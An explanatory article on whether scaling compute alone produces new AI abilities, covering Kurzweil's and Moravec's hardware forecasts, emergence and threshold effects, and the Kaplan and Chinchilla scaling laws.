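# Can more computing power alone produce new abilities? Kurzweil's projections and the scaling debate

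## What brute-force scaling means, and three kinds of qualitative gain

Brute-force scaling means improving a computer system by giving essentially the same method more computing power, a larger model or more data. People who study artificial intelligence disagree about whether enough scaling gives machines new kinds of abilities or only more of the abilities they already had, at a rising price. Much of the current argument concerns language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict the next word, but people have made similar arguments about chess programs and forecasts of hardware speed.

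There are four common answers to whether more computing power alone can produce new abilities. The inventor Ray Kurzweil (2004), in *What's Your Law?*, argued that each stage of technology supplies the tools for the next, so progress itself speeds up exponentially. The computer scientist Rich Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, argued that general methods able to use more and more computation end up beating methods built on researchers' own knowledge. The chess researchers who, in Sutton's account, lost to "brute force" search replied that it might win at chess but was not a general strategy. Others accept the gains but focus on the cost. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, observe that much of the progress on advanced tests came only with costlier models, although they also find that the price of any fixed level of performance falls fast.

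### The basic terms

Compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in a computation. It is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, which Our World in Data (2025) defines as single additions, subtractions, multiplications or divisions. FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures speed, so a slow chip can do as much computing as a fast one if it runs for longer. *Estimation*, a guide from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, calculates the compute used to train an image model. The training took about 2,500 chip-days, equivalent to 100 chips running for 25 days, on chips with a top speed of 125 trillion FLOP/s. Because training runs lose time moving data through memory and networks, the guide assumes 30% of the top speed, which gives a total of about 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

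Language models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple units joined by links of varying strength. Training adjusts the numbers that set these strengths, which are called parameters. A layer that links each of 1,024 units to each of 4,096 others has about 4.2 million parameters.

Training compute is the computation used once to build a model, and inference compute is the computation used each time the model answers. For an ordinary language model, both can be estimated roughly from the number of parameters and the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) processed. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, count about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, for every token that passes through the network. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter and takes about twice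 as many operations, bringing the total to about six per parameter per token. Training a model with one billion parameters on 20 billion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10¹⁰, or 1.2 × 10²⁰ floating-point operations (FLOP). Writing a 500-token answer takes about 2 × 10⁹ × 500, or 10¹² FLOP, roughly a hundred-millionth of that. The developer can increase inference compute without changing the model, for instance by having it write 5,000 tokens of working before it answers.

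Loss is a model's average prediction error on text, and lower is better. The usual measure is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 1/2 gives a loss of 0.69, 1/10 gives 2.3, and 1 gives 0. Because loss is averaged over all sorts of text, it doesn't show whether a model can do long division, and much of the dispute is about how loss relates to such abilities.

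Price-performance is the computing speed that a fixed, inflation-adjusted sum buys. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) expresses it in FLOP/s per US dollar. A chip that runs at 100 trillion FLOP/s and costs $20,000 delivers 5 billion FLOP/s per dollar. A successor with four times the speed at twice the price delivers 10 billion.

A quantity that grows by a factor of g each year doubles every ln 2 / ln g years, which is called its doubling time. Epoch AI estimates that the performance bought by the average dollar spent on AI chips has grown by about 49% a year since 2023, which gives a doubling time of 1.7 years. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, which gives a doubling time of 5.2 months. Training compute can grow this much faster than performance per dollar because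 developers also buy more chips and run them for longer.

A developer is scaling by brute force if they make a network ten times larger and train it on correspondingly more text, while keeping its design and training procedure the same. So is a chess programmer who moves an unchanged program to a faster machine. A developer who finds a procedure that reaches the same loss with half the compute has made algorithmic progress. The opening definition says "essentially the same method" because nobody builds a network a hundred times larger without changing some settings. Enlarging one ingredient alone also doesn't help much. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of neural networks, distinguishes a network too small to represent what its data contain from one too large for its data to train properly.

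### Exponential, power-law and logarithmic relations

A quantity grows exponentially when it increases by the same factor over every period of the same length. Something that doubles every two years grows 32-fold in ten years and about 1,000-fold in twenty.

Under a power law, multiplying the input by a given factor always multiplies the output by a corresponding factor. In Kaplan and colleagues' fit, each doubling of the parameter count multiplies the loss by about 0.95 if data are plentiful. Ten doublings make the network about 1,000 times larger and reduce the loss to about 60% of its starting value.

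In a logarithmic relation, multiplying the input by a given factor always adds the same amount to the output. If every doubling of a chess program's speed added 50 points to its rating (an invented figure), then two, four and eight times the speed would add 50, 100 and 150 points.

A scaling law is a fitted formula, commonly a power law, that relates loss to compute, model size or data. Many versions include a floor of loss that no amount of scale removes, so only the excess above it shrinks. When both axes are logarithmic, that excess falls along a nearly straight line. The slope varies between settings, and *From Approximation to Emergence* advises treating a scaling law as a local description of data, not as a theorem.

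Both the power law for loss and the logarithmic relation in the chess example involve diminishing returns: each equal gain takes a larger addition of compute than the one before. Progress over time need not slow, however. If compute doubles every year and each doubling adds 50 rating points, the program gains 50 points a year for as long as the doubling lasts. A plot of strength against years then shows steady progress, even though a plot of strength against operations or money flattens. People can agree on all these numbers and still disagree about the outlook, because it depends on how long anyone can keep paying for the doublings.

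### Crossing a threshold, an abrupt gain and a new mechanism

When people call a gain qualitative, they may mean that a smooth improvement has crossed a threshold they care about, such as the strength of the world chess champion. The threshold matters because of something outside the system, such as a title, a pass mark, or the wage of a person who does the same job. The system's progress may be no different at that point.

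A gain is abrupt when a score stays near chance over a wide range of scale and then rises steeply. On a test with four choices per question, five models, each twice the size of the one before, might score 25%, 26%, 25%, 27% and then 60%. Wei, Tay and colleagues had this pattern in mind in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) when they called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it.

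A new mechanism is a way of computing the answer that smaller or less trained versions of the system lack. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) proposes reserving the word "emergence" for something close to this, where a network performs a task well because it has formed new, more compact internal representations. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that this standard requires researchers to look for an internal mechanism behind each supposed emergent ability instead of relying on test scores alone.

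Scores cannot establish whether a system has acquired a new mechanism, as two imaginary programs for adding two-digit numbers show. One stores the answers to all 8,100 possible sums, while the other adds column by column and carries. Both score 100% on two-digit numbers, and only a test with three-digit numbers, which are not in the table, would distinguish them. If a network switched from the table to the column method during training, its score on two-digit numbers would stay the same. It would have acquired a new mechanism without an abrupt gain or crossing a threshold.

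Other cases where one kind of gain occurs without another are just as easy to construct. A chess program that runs the same search on ever faster hardware can improve steadily until it passes the champion's rating, without changing how it chooses a move. A model whose score jumps from 25% to 45% on an exam with a pass mark of 60% has improved abruptly but still fails. The three kinds of gain can also occur together, but evidence for one is weak evidence for the others. Beating a champion does not show that a machine uses a new mechanism, and a model can develop one even if its loss falls smoothly.

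### How a steady improvement can look like a jump

Comparison with a rival is one way to turn an even improvement into an apparent leap. The Elo rating, which bears the name of the physicist Arpad Elo, is a scale of playing strength on which the difference between two ratings predicts the expected score. A win counts as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0, so an expected score of 75% can mean three wins in four games or an even mix of wins and draws. Glickman and Doan (2025), in *The US Chess Rating system*, give the standard formula, which for a player whose rating exceeds the opponent's by d points is:

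E = 1/(1 + 10^(-d/400))

A player 400 points behind can expect to score about 9%, an equal player 50%, a player 200 points ahead about 76%, and a player 400 points ahead about 91%. A 400-point lead thus means odds of ten to one, as Berg explains in *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess*. The number 400 is a convention. According to course notes in the University at Buffalo's *Analyzing Cognitive Tendencies From Chess Data* (2024), Elo wanted a 200-point lead, the width of a "class" in an older American system, to mean a score of about 75%.

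Suppose a program starts 1,000 rating points below the world champion and gains 50 points every year. Its expected score against the champion rises from 0.3% to 0.4% in the first year and reaches only 9% after twelve years. The program draws level after twenty years, and its expected score reaches 91% after twenty-eight. Near parity, the same 50-point gain raises the expected score by about 7 percentage points, nearly seventy times as much as in the first year. A title match exaggerates the change further because it has a single winner. Over 24 games, the program could expect 8.6 points when it trails by 100 rating points and 15.4 points four years later, when it leads by 100, but newspapers would report only that a machine had replaced a human as champion.

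The formula is an approximation and is least reliable when ratings are far apart. Berg checked it against about 2.1 million games between strong human players and found that the weaker side tended to do somewhat better than predicted. Correcting for this would slightly improve the program's predicted results in its early years, but the curve would still not be a straight line.

Compounding can produce a similar effect without a rival. If a task needs n correct steps in a row, and a model gets each step right with probability p, it completes the task with probability pⁿ. The table shows this probability for ten steps and the number of steps at which the model's chance of a perfect run falls to one half.

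| Accuracy per step | Success on a 10-step task | Steps at even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 1 |
| 0.8 | 11% | 3 |
| 0.9 | 35% | 7 |
| 0.95 | 60% | 14 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 69 |

If four models have accuracies per step of 0.5, 0.65, 0.8 and 0.95, they improve by equal amounts, but their scores on the ten-step task are 0.1%, 1.3%, 11% and 60%. On a chart, the first two models seem to fail, the third shows some ability and the fourth seems to make a breakthrough. If researchers gave credit for each correct step, the same models would score 50%, 65%, 80% and 95%, along a straight line. Where the rise appears also depends on the task length the researchers choose. With 100 steps, an accuracy of 0.95 yields a success rate of only 0.6%, and 0.99 yields 37%. Wei and colleagues warn that all-or-nothing scoring may make small compounding gains look like emergence, though they consider this at best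 an incomplete explanation of what they observed.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the same arithmetic to question whether small gains are really small. If a model's accuracy per step is p, the number of steps it can complete with an overall success rate of s is about ln(s)/ln(p), the formula behind the last column of the table. Raising p from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles the length of the task, and raising it from 0.95 to 0.99 multiplies the length by about five. Once accuracy is high, halving the error rate roughly doubles the length, so a small gain in accuracy per step can let a model complete much longer tasks.

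The calculation assumes that every step is equally likely to succeed, whatever happened before, and that the model never corrects a mistake. Sinha and colleagues adopt these assumptions only for illustration. In their experiments, models had to keep a running sum over many turns. Accuracy fell as the task went on, and it fell further when the record of earlier turns contained errors. A model whose accuracy falls in this way finishes fewer long tasks than the formula predicts from its accuracy on the first step, while one that corrects its mistakes can finish more.

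## Kurzweil's argument from the growth of computing power

The roboticist Hans Moravec was among the researchers estimating how much hardware would match a human brain long before Kurzweil put dates to it. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls that in the early 1970s his mainframe was far too slow for even simple stereoscopic vision in real time, so matching a whole nervous system had to be even further off. His adviser John McCarthy, a founder of the field, thought existing computers were fast enough and that AI lacked theoretical breakthroughs, which he jokingly put at "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins". Kurzweil gave hardware the same weight as Moravec did, and added a theory of why computers improve and a curve from which he projected dates decades ahead.

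### Moravec's comparison of computers with the retina

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) estimated the brain's computing power from that of the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. He chose the retina because biologists understood it well and robot vision programs did a similar job. About a million fibres carry its output to the brain, and each signals an edge or a movement in one patch of the image roughly ten times a second. A vision program needed about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, so the retina's work takes 100 × 1,000,000 × 10, or a billion, instructions per second, which is 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec estimated 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second, for the whole brain.

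The last multiplication is right only if a given volume of brain does about as much computing as the same volume of retina. Moravec also assumed very efficient programs that reproduce the combined function of groups of about a thousand neurons, and he conceded that simulating individual neurons would probably take more computing power. As a check, he pointed to Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. He estimated its chess-playing speed at 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of his figure for the brain. The two figures are consistent if Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, which Moravec thought plausible but had no way to measure.

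Moravec expected ability to follow speed because of the history of AI. General computer power grew 100,000-fold between 1960 and 1990, but individual AI programs still ran at about 1 MIPS, because research groups multiplied and bought cheaper machines. Moravec blamed this for thirty years of slow progress. The power available to each program then doubled yearly, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998, and programs began to read text and recognise speech. Faster machines also changed the methods. At about 10 MIPS, programs that read printed text relied on hand-built feature detectors. Above 100 MIPS, some programs could learn unusual typefaces from examples. If Moravec is right, extra compute not only speeds up old programs but also makes learning practical.

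In a published exchange, the economist Robin Hanson asked Hans Moravec what drove progress (Hanson and Moravec, 1998). If it was the speed of the median researcher's computer, Hanson wrote, the field could advance faster by giving a few researchers supercomputers and firing the rest. The historical evidence is weak on this point. Hardware and results improved together in the 1990s, but that doesn't separate the effect of speed from the effects of people and ideas.

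Moravec set his target price at about $1,000, since a humanlike machine makes economic sense only if it costs less than a human. Going from 500 MIPS to 100 million MIPS takes almost 18 doublings. At one doubling a year, the pace he saw in the late 1990s, that would take until about 2016; at 18 months per doubling, until 2024; and at two years, until 2033. He forecast the 2020s. In an essay from the late 1970s, *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, he had wrongly forecast that a millionfold gap between computers and nervous systems could close in ten years.

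### Forty-nine machines and five technologies

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) plotted the computing speed that $1,000 bought, in constant dollars, for 49 famous calculators and computers across the twentieth century. Steady exponential growth forms a straight line on a logarithmic axis, but his points curved upwards. He estimated that speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. Moravec's plot of 150 machines also curves upwards.

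The points span five technologies, which Kurzweil calls paradigms: electromechanical calculators, relay machines, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, describes only the fifth. He expected it to end by 2019, when transistors would be a few atoms wide, but did not think this would stop the larger trend.

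Kurzweil bases his argument on the way one technology replaces another. *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)* (2004) describes the life of each paradigm as an S-curve, in which growth starts slowly, speeds up, then levels off as the technology matures. As it levels off, investors put money into a successor, which has usually found a niche already. Engineers in the 1950s kept shrinking vacuum tubes until they could no longer maintain the vacuum, and by then transistors had a strong market in portable radios. The long exponential is a chain of these S-curves. Kurzweil predicted that the sixth paradigm would be three-dimensional circuits, perhaps built from carbon nanotubes.

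By 2001 computing had moved from one paradigm to the next four times. That doesn't guarantee a fifth shift, or that it would arrive on time, but Kurzweil expects one because of two feedback loops. First, better tools help build better tools. Engineers designed the first computers with pencil and paper, but by the early 2000s, he told the online forum Edge, they set some high-level parameters and software worked out twelve levels of intermediate design. Second, cheaper computing attracts more spending on computing. Together, these loops make up the law of accelerating returns.

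Kurzweil applies the law to all technology and to biological evolution. He claims that the overall pace of progress doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. The total is about 20,000 if each decade is counted at the rate reached by its end, but about 15,000 if the rate doubles continuously. The larger problem is that overall progress has no unit. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) supports the claim with fifteen lists of milestones in biological and technological history, on which the gaps between events shrink toward the present. People who compile such lists may divide the recent past more finely, which would produce the same pattern. The record for computers is much better evidence, because anyone can look up a machine's speed and price.

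### The model and its solution

Kurzweil's model has three variables. V is computing power per unit of cost, W is the knowledge of how to build computers, and t is time. In the simplest version, power is proportional to knowledge, and knowledge accumulates at a rate proportional to power:

V = c₁W

dW/dt = c₂V

Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W. Knowledge grows at a rate proportional to its current amount, so both W and V rise exponentially with a fixed doubling time, as in an ordinary Moore's law.

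The plot of 49 machines has a shrinking doubling time, and to explain it Kurzweil adds N, the amount of money that people spend on computation, which also grows exponentially. Knowledge now accumulates with the total amount of computing in use, N times V:

N = c₃e^(c₄t)

dW/dt = c₂NV = c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄t)W

Dividing both sides by W leaves the growth rate of knowledge on the left and an exponential on the right. Writing k for c₁c₂c₃ and W₀ for knowledge at time zero, integration gives:

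W = W₀ exp[(k/c₄)(e^(c₄t) − 1)]

V is c₁ times this. The exponent is now itself an exponential, so the growth is doubly exponential, meaning the growth rate rises by a fixed percentage every year.

The 2001 essay gives a different formula, V = a(b^(ct))^(dt), which equals a·b^(cdt²) because raising a power to a power multiplies the exponents. Its growth rate rises linearly with time. If the rate doubled between years 50 and 100, it would double again by year 200, whereas in a true double exponential it would do so by year 150. The error doesn't affect Kurzweil's forecasts, which come from a separate curve of the correct form, and he solves the equations correctly in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*.

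The appendix also covers faster kinds of growth. If knowledge grew at a rate proportional to its square, it would become infinite at a finite date. Kurzweil finds infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world of apparently finite matter and energy, and he thinks the data fit a double exponential. He defines the Singularity as a period in which technology changes so fast that it transforms human life irreversibly. In the book's *Epilogue* (2005), he estimates that the universe's capacity for intelligence is finite, at about 10⁹⁰ calculations per second.

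The argument depends mostly on the equation for dW/dt, in which a given amount of computing adds as much knowledge late in the process as early on. If improvements became harder to find as knowledge accumulated, so that dW/dt rose only with the square root of W, then W in the simple version of the model would eventually grow with the square of time rather than exponentially. Kurzweil thinks his assumptions are cautious, because independent innovations multiply each other's effects. For example, a better circuit that doubles speed and a better processor design that doubles it again make a machine four times as fast. Whether this outweighs the growing difficulty of finding such innovations is an empirical question.

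### The fitted curve

The curve that Kurzweil fitted to the twentieth-century machines is:

calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

For the year 2000, the fraction is 1 and the exponent is 6 × 3.4 − 11 = 9.4, so $1,000 buys 10^9.4, or about 2.5 billion, calculations per second. For 1900, the exponent is −5, so $1,000 buys one calculation every 28 hours. The curve's doubling time shrinks from 4.1 years in 1900 to 2.2 in 1950, 1.2 in 2000 and 0.9 in 2023. The 2023 figure is already shorter than the 1.7 years that Epoch AI has estimated for AI chips since then.

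The curve has the same form as the model's solution, but the numbers don't match. The curve's growth rate rises by about 1.2% a year, which in the model is the growth rate of spending on computation, and Kurzweil expected spending to grow much faster. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015), an analysis of his 2005 forecasts, cites his estimate that the world's annual spending on computation was more than $100 billion and would reach $1 trillion by 2030, a rise of up to 10% a year. So the curve summarises the data but doesn't confirm the explanation.

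This matters for extrapolation because most of the forecast growth comes after the period covered by the data. If price-performance had kept doubling every 1.2 years after 2000, without accelerating further, $1,000 would buy enough computing power to match Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's capacity in about 2028. If it had doubled every two years, that would happen around 2046.

### The brain estimate and the dates

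Kurzweil counts the brain's connections. He multiplies 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and by 200 calculations per second in each connection:

10¹¹ × 10³ × 200 = 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second

This is 200 times Moravec's figure, and Kurzweil called it conservatively high. Ten billion such brains, his round number for the human race, would perform 2 × 10²⁶ calculations per second. He gave four dates in 2001:

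| Computing capacity | Price | Forecast date |
|---|---|---|
| One human brain | $1,000 | 2023 |
| One human brain | 1 cent | 2037 |
| All human brains | $1,000 | 2049 |
| All human brains | 1 cent | 2059 |

All four follow from the fitted curve, which reaches each level within the year given. From 2000 onwards, however, Kurzweil counts the simple calculations of a neural network, which he thought would cost at most a hundredth as much as those of an ordinary processor. He equated a factor of 100 with about six years of growth, so for conventional calculations the first date would be closer to 2029.

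The 2005 appendix halves the brain estimate to 10¹⁶ calculations per second, which Kurzweil considers enough to reproduce what each region of the brain does. It keeps the first three dates, which is consistent because halving the estimate moves a date by less than a year on such a steep curve. Simulating every neuron and connection in detail would need about 10¹⁹ calculations per second, which the curve reaches around 2031. In Forbes' *Long Live AI* (2005), he gave an earlier date for 10¹⁶, relying on the semiconductor industry's projections. He expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power by around 2020. The German trade paper Computerwoche lists the same date among his forecasts, followed by computers able to simulate the entire brain in 2025.

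Kurzweil forecast later dates for intelligence than for hardware. He bet that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, which requires a machine to be indistinguishable from a person in conversation. The publisher's text for his book *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) still gives 2029 as his date for human-level intelligence.

Kurzweil dated the Singularity to 2045, and AI Impacts reconstructed his reasoning. He projected that in the early 2030s the world would add about as much computing capacity each year as all living human brains possess, but he did not consider this a profound enough change. By the mid-2040s, he projected, $1,000 would buy 10²⁶ calculations per second, and spending $1 trillion a year would add a billion times the capacity of all human brains annually. The curve in the book's appendix doesn't reach that price until around 2049, slightly later than this projection.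 AI Impacts also found no reason why a billionfold excess should mark the Singularity when rough equality should not. The date therefore depends on a judgment about how much computing capacity is enough, as well as on the price of hardware.

### How exponential growth pays for exponential costs

Kurzweil's dates are not very sensitive to his estimate of the brain's computing power. The physicist Roger Penrose had suggested that tiny structures inside neurons carry out quantum computing, which would make the brain far more powerful than a count of its connections implies. Kurzweil saw little evidence for this, but he calculated how much greater complexity would delay his dates. If neurons were a thousand times more complex than he assumed, hardware that matches the brain would arrive about 9 years later. A factor of a million would delay it by 17 years, and a factor of a billion by about 24.

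Kurzweil answers the objection about diminishing returns with the same arithmetic. If each step in ability takes 1,000 times as much compute as the one before, and price-performance doubles every year, a developer with a fixed budget can take one step every ten years. On Kurzweil's curve, the doubling time also shrinks, so the steps take 9, then 8, then 7 years.

The reply is sound if two conditions hold. First, computing has to keep getting cheaper at close to the projected rate. With a doubling time of two years instead of one, each thousandfold step takes twenty years instead of ten. Second, the step has to be one that more computing power can achieve. Even an exponential fall in the price of operations doesn't help with a problem that nobody knows how to turn into operations. Kurzweil's critics focus on this second condition.

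### Where the software comes from

Kurzweil argues that a computer as fast as the brain would still need the right software to be intelligent. In the 2001 essay, he calls sufficient hardware "a necessary but not sufficient condition" and says the organisation and content of the computation are critical too. In *The Singularity*, a talk published by Edge, he concedes that the software is the more controversial half of his forecast and that without it one would have only "an extremely fast calculator".

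Kurzweil found copying the brain the most compelling route. Researchers would scan it in ever finer detail, work out what each region does and write programs that do the same. His main example was a model of part of the human hearing system by the researcher Lloyd Watts, which ran in real time and could locate and identify sounds. Kurzweil also argued that the brain's basic design has to be fairly compact, since the human genome holds about a billion bytes and the brain's design takes up perhaps 100 million once repetition is removed. The rest of what an adult brain contains comes from experience.

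He also expected this work to accelerate, and often compared it with the sequencing of the human genome. He writes in *The Singularity Is Near* that in 1990 biochemists had just spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of the genome. At a constant rate, the job would have taken 10,000 years. If output doubled every year, it would take between 13 and 14 years, with about half the work done in the last year, which is roughly what happened. He argued that the resolution of brain scanners and the size of brain databases were likewise doubling about once a year.

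Sequencing a genome, though, means repeating one well-defined operation three billion times, so a faster machine can do more of the work. Understanding a brain region may not break down into repeated steps like that. AI Impacts points out that Kurzweil never measured the growth of understanding in years or compared it with the growth of hardware, so it is unclear whether the software would be ready in time. The Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves criticized the forecast on this point.

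The essay describes a second route, through training. Kurzweil expected people to build systems that combined large neural networks with other methods and could learn from written documents. He wrote that computers would read and understand text on their own by the second decade of the century, and could then read all the world's literature. Present-day language models are closer to this route than to the one based on brain scans. Training also gives extra computing power a larger role in the argument, because the same machines that run a trained network can train it, and nobody has to work out beforehand what each part of the network should do.

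Kurzweil's estimates leave out the computation needed for training. His figure of 2 × 10¹⁶ operations per second is, on his assumptions, fast enough to run a brain whose contents are already in place. In the Edge talk, he imagined giving a machine a twenty-year education in a few weeks or days. Running one brain for twenty years would take about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations. To complete them in three weeks, a machine would have to be about 350 times as fast as the $1,000 computer he forecast for 2023.

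## The argument that general learning methods improve with compute

Kurzweil expected researchers to get much of the design of an intelligent machine from brain scans. Some later writers and developers dropped that step. They argue that a simple learning method will find the software, given enough compute and data. Their main evidence comes from measurements of how language models improve as they grow.

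### The bitter lesson and the scaling hypothesis

Sutton bases his argument on the history of AI, in which building researchers' knowledge into programs helped at first and then stopped helping. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, programs that relied on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract lost to statistical models that did far more computation. Go programmers put enormous effort into avoiding search, but programs that combined search with learning from self-play later did much better. Vision researchers wrote programs to look for edges and cylinders, until neural networks that learned from examples what to look for replaced them. Sutton concludes that people should build in only methods for discovering things, and he names search and learning as the two methods that seem to keep improving with more computation.

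In each of these cases, both the method and the amount of compute changed. Self-play was a new idea in Go, and so were statistical models in speech recognition. The history is therefore good evidence about which ideas work well when compute is abundant, but weaker evidence for brute-force scaling, where the method stays the same.

After OpenAI announced its language model GPT-3, the writer Gwern Branwen made a bolder claim in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020). His "strong" scaling hypothesis is that scale is enough by itself once researchers have a network design that works at any size. They can simply train ever larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge as the easiest way to do well on all the data. In the "weak" version, which he attributes to the AI company DeepMind, researchers still have to invent the parts of an intelligent system one by one, and compute helps them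 search for the right algorithms and then enlarge each part.

Dario Amodei, who worked on scaling at OpenAI and now heads the AI company Anthropic, reached a similar view early. In February 2026 he told Dwarkesh Patel, in the interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that he still holds the hypothesis he wrote down in 2017 as "The Big Blob of Compute". He argues that clever techniques matter little compared with about seven factors. These include raw compute, the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, and an objective that a model can keep pursuing at any scale. The remaining factors keep the calculation numerically stable. Compute is only one item on Amodei's list, so by his account a developer with unlimited chips but narrow data would fail.

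Amodei recalls giving the idea even odds when he first saw the scaling results in 2019. By 2026 he gave a 90% chance that AI would amount to "a country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years. Most of his remaining technical doubt concerned work that is hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. His company sells such models, and his estimates are judgments that cannot be derived from a fitted curve.

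The argument depends less on progress in chips than Kurzweil's does. Sutton, like Kurzweil, counts on the falling cost of computation. Branwen and Amodei also count on developers spending more and running many chips in parallel on one training job. GPT-3 has 117 times as many parameters as GPT-2, released the year before, so each training token took over a hundred times as much compute. On Kurzweil's curve, the computing power that $1,000 buys would have roughly doubled in that time. Branwen put the cost of training GPT-3 at about $5 million and thought that $10 million to $100 million might pay for a model with trillions of parameters, but he saw no organisation willing to try. Growth that depends on spending can also stop for commercial reasons. According to Fortune (2026), Amodei said Anthropic was spending relatively cautiously because even a slight miscalculation could ruin the company.

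### How researchers fit a scaling law

Researchers find a scaling law by training many models and comparing their losses. Kaplan and colleagues trained networks with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens, taken from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Nearly all were transformers, the design behind GPT-2 and GPT-3. The team varied one ingredient while keeping the others plentiful, and measured the loss on text that the models had not seen in training. On logarithmic axes the points lay close to a straight line, whose slope gives the exponent of a power law and whose height gives the constant:

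L(N) = (N₀/N)^0.076

L(D) = (D₀/D)^0.095

L(C) = (C₀/C)^0.050

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (excluding those that only encode the vocabulary), D is the number of training tokens, and C is the training compute. N₀ is 8.8 × 10¹³ parameters and D₀ is 5.4 × 10¹³ tokens. C₀ is 3.1 × 10⁸ petaflop/s-days, where one petaflop/s-day is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. These constants depend on how the researchers split text into tokens and have no deeper meaning. The compute formula assumes that the developer chooses the best model size for each budget.

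With plentiful data, the formula gives a loss of 2.83 for a model with 100 million parameters and 2.38 for one with a billion. Ten times as much compute lowers the loss by about 11%, so halving the loss takes about a million times as much compute.

A further formula covers the case where model size and data both limit the result:

L(N, D) = [(N₀/N)^0.74 + D₀/D]^0.103

The refitted values of N₀ and D₀ differ slightly from the earlier ones. If a developer enlarges the model but not the data, the first term shrinks while the second stays the same, and the loss stops improving.

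The shape of the network mattered little. At a fixed parameter count, varying the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 changed the loss by only a few percent. The type of network mattered more. LSTMs, an older design, matched transformers on words near the start of a passage but fell behind on later words, where prediction depends on text further back.

Kaplan and colleagues also worked out how to divide a growing compute budget, C, between model size and training data. They found that the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the data as C^0.27, so a developer with ten times the compute should make the model more than five times larger and use less than twice as much text. At around a trillion parameters, this approach leads to a contradiction, because the compute formula predicts a lower loss than the data formula allows for so little text. The team concluded that their laws must break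 down by that point, though it could be ten times higher or lower.

### Why the advice on size and data changed

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and came to a different division. They described the loss as a sum:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because what people write is not fully predictable. A/N^α is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from limited training on a limited amount of data. A computer finds the five constants A, B, E, α and β by adjusting them until the predicted losses are as close as possible to the measured ones. The fitting method keeps a few odd runs from dominating the result.

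Training takes about 6ND operations, so at a fixed budget a larger model has to see fewer tokens. The loss is lowest where

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

At that point, making the model 1% larger would reduce the loss as much as adding 1% more data. The best model size, N, grows as C^(β/(α+β)), and the best amount of data, D, grows as C^(α/(α+β)), where C is compute. If α and β are equal, both grow with the square root of compute, so a developer with 100 times the compute should use a model ten times larger and ten times as much text.

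The team checked this in two other ways. First, they trained models of several sizes for four different lengths of time each and noted which had the lowest loss at each level of compute. Second, they fixed nine compute budgets, trained models of many sizes at each, and found the size with the lowest loss. The best model size grew as compute to the power of 0.50 by the first method and 0.49 by the second, whereas Kaplan and colleagues had found 0.73.

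Much of the gap comes from the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers lower it gradually over a run, and a model does best if the decline ends about when training does. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for all their models and measured some losses partway through training, before the rate had come down, so those losses were too high. The error is largest for the shortest runs. At a small compute budget, large models train on the fewest tokens, so they look worse than they are and the best size seems too small. The error shrinks as the budget grows, which makes the best size appear to increase faster than it does. Hoffmann and colleagues add that many of the earlier models were very small, and that the true relation curves slightly.

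"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" (2022) recommends increasing model size and training text in equal proportion as compute grows. It tests this advice by comparing Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, with Chinchilla, which used about the same training compute but had a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, while Gopher scored 60.0%. Chinchilla's smaller size also makes it cheaper to run. The two models differed slightly in training procedure and in how text was split into tokens, but most of the gain seems to come from dividing the same compute better between model size and text. That makes it algorithmic progress, even though it came from research on scaling.

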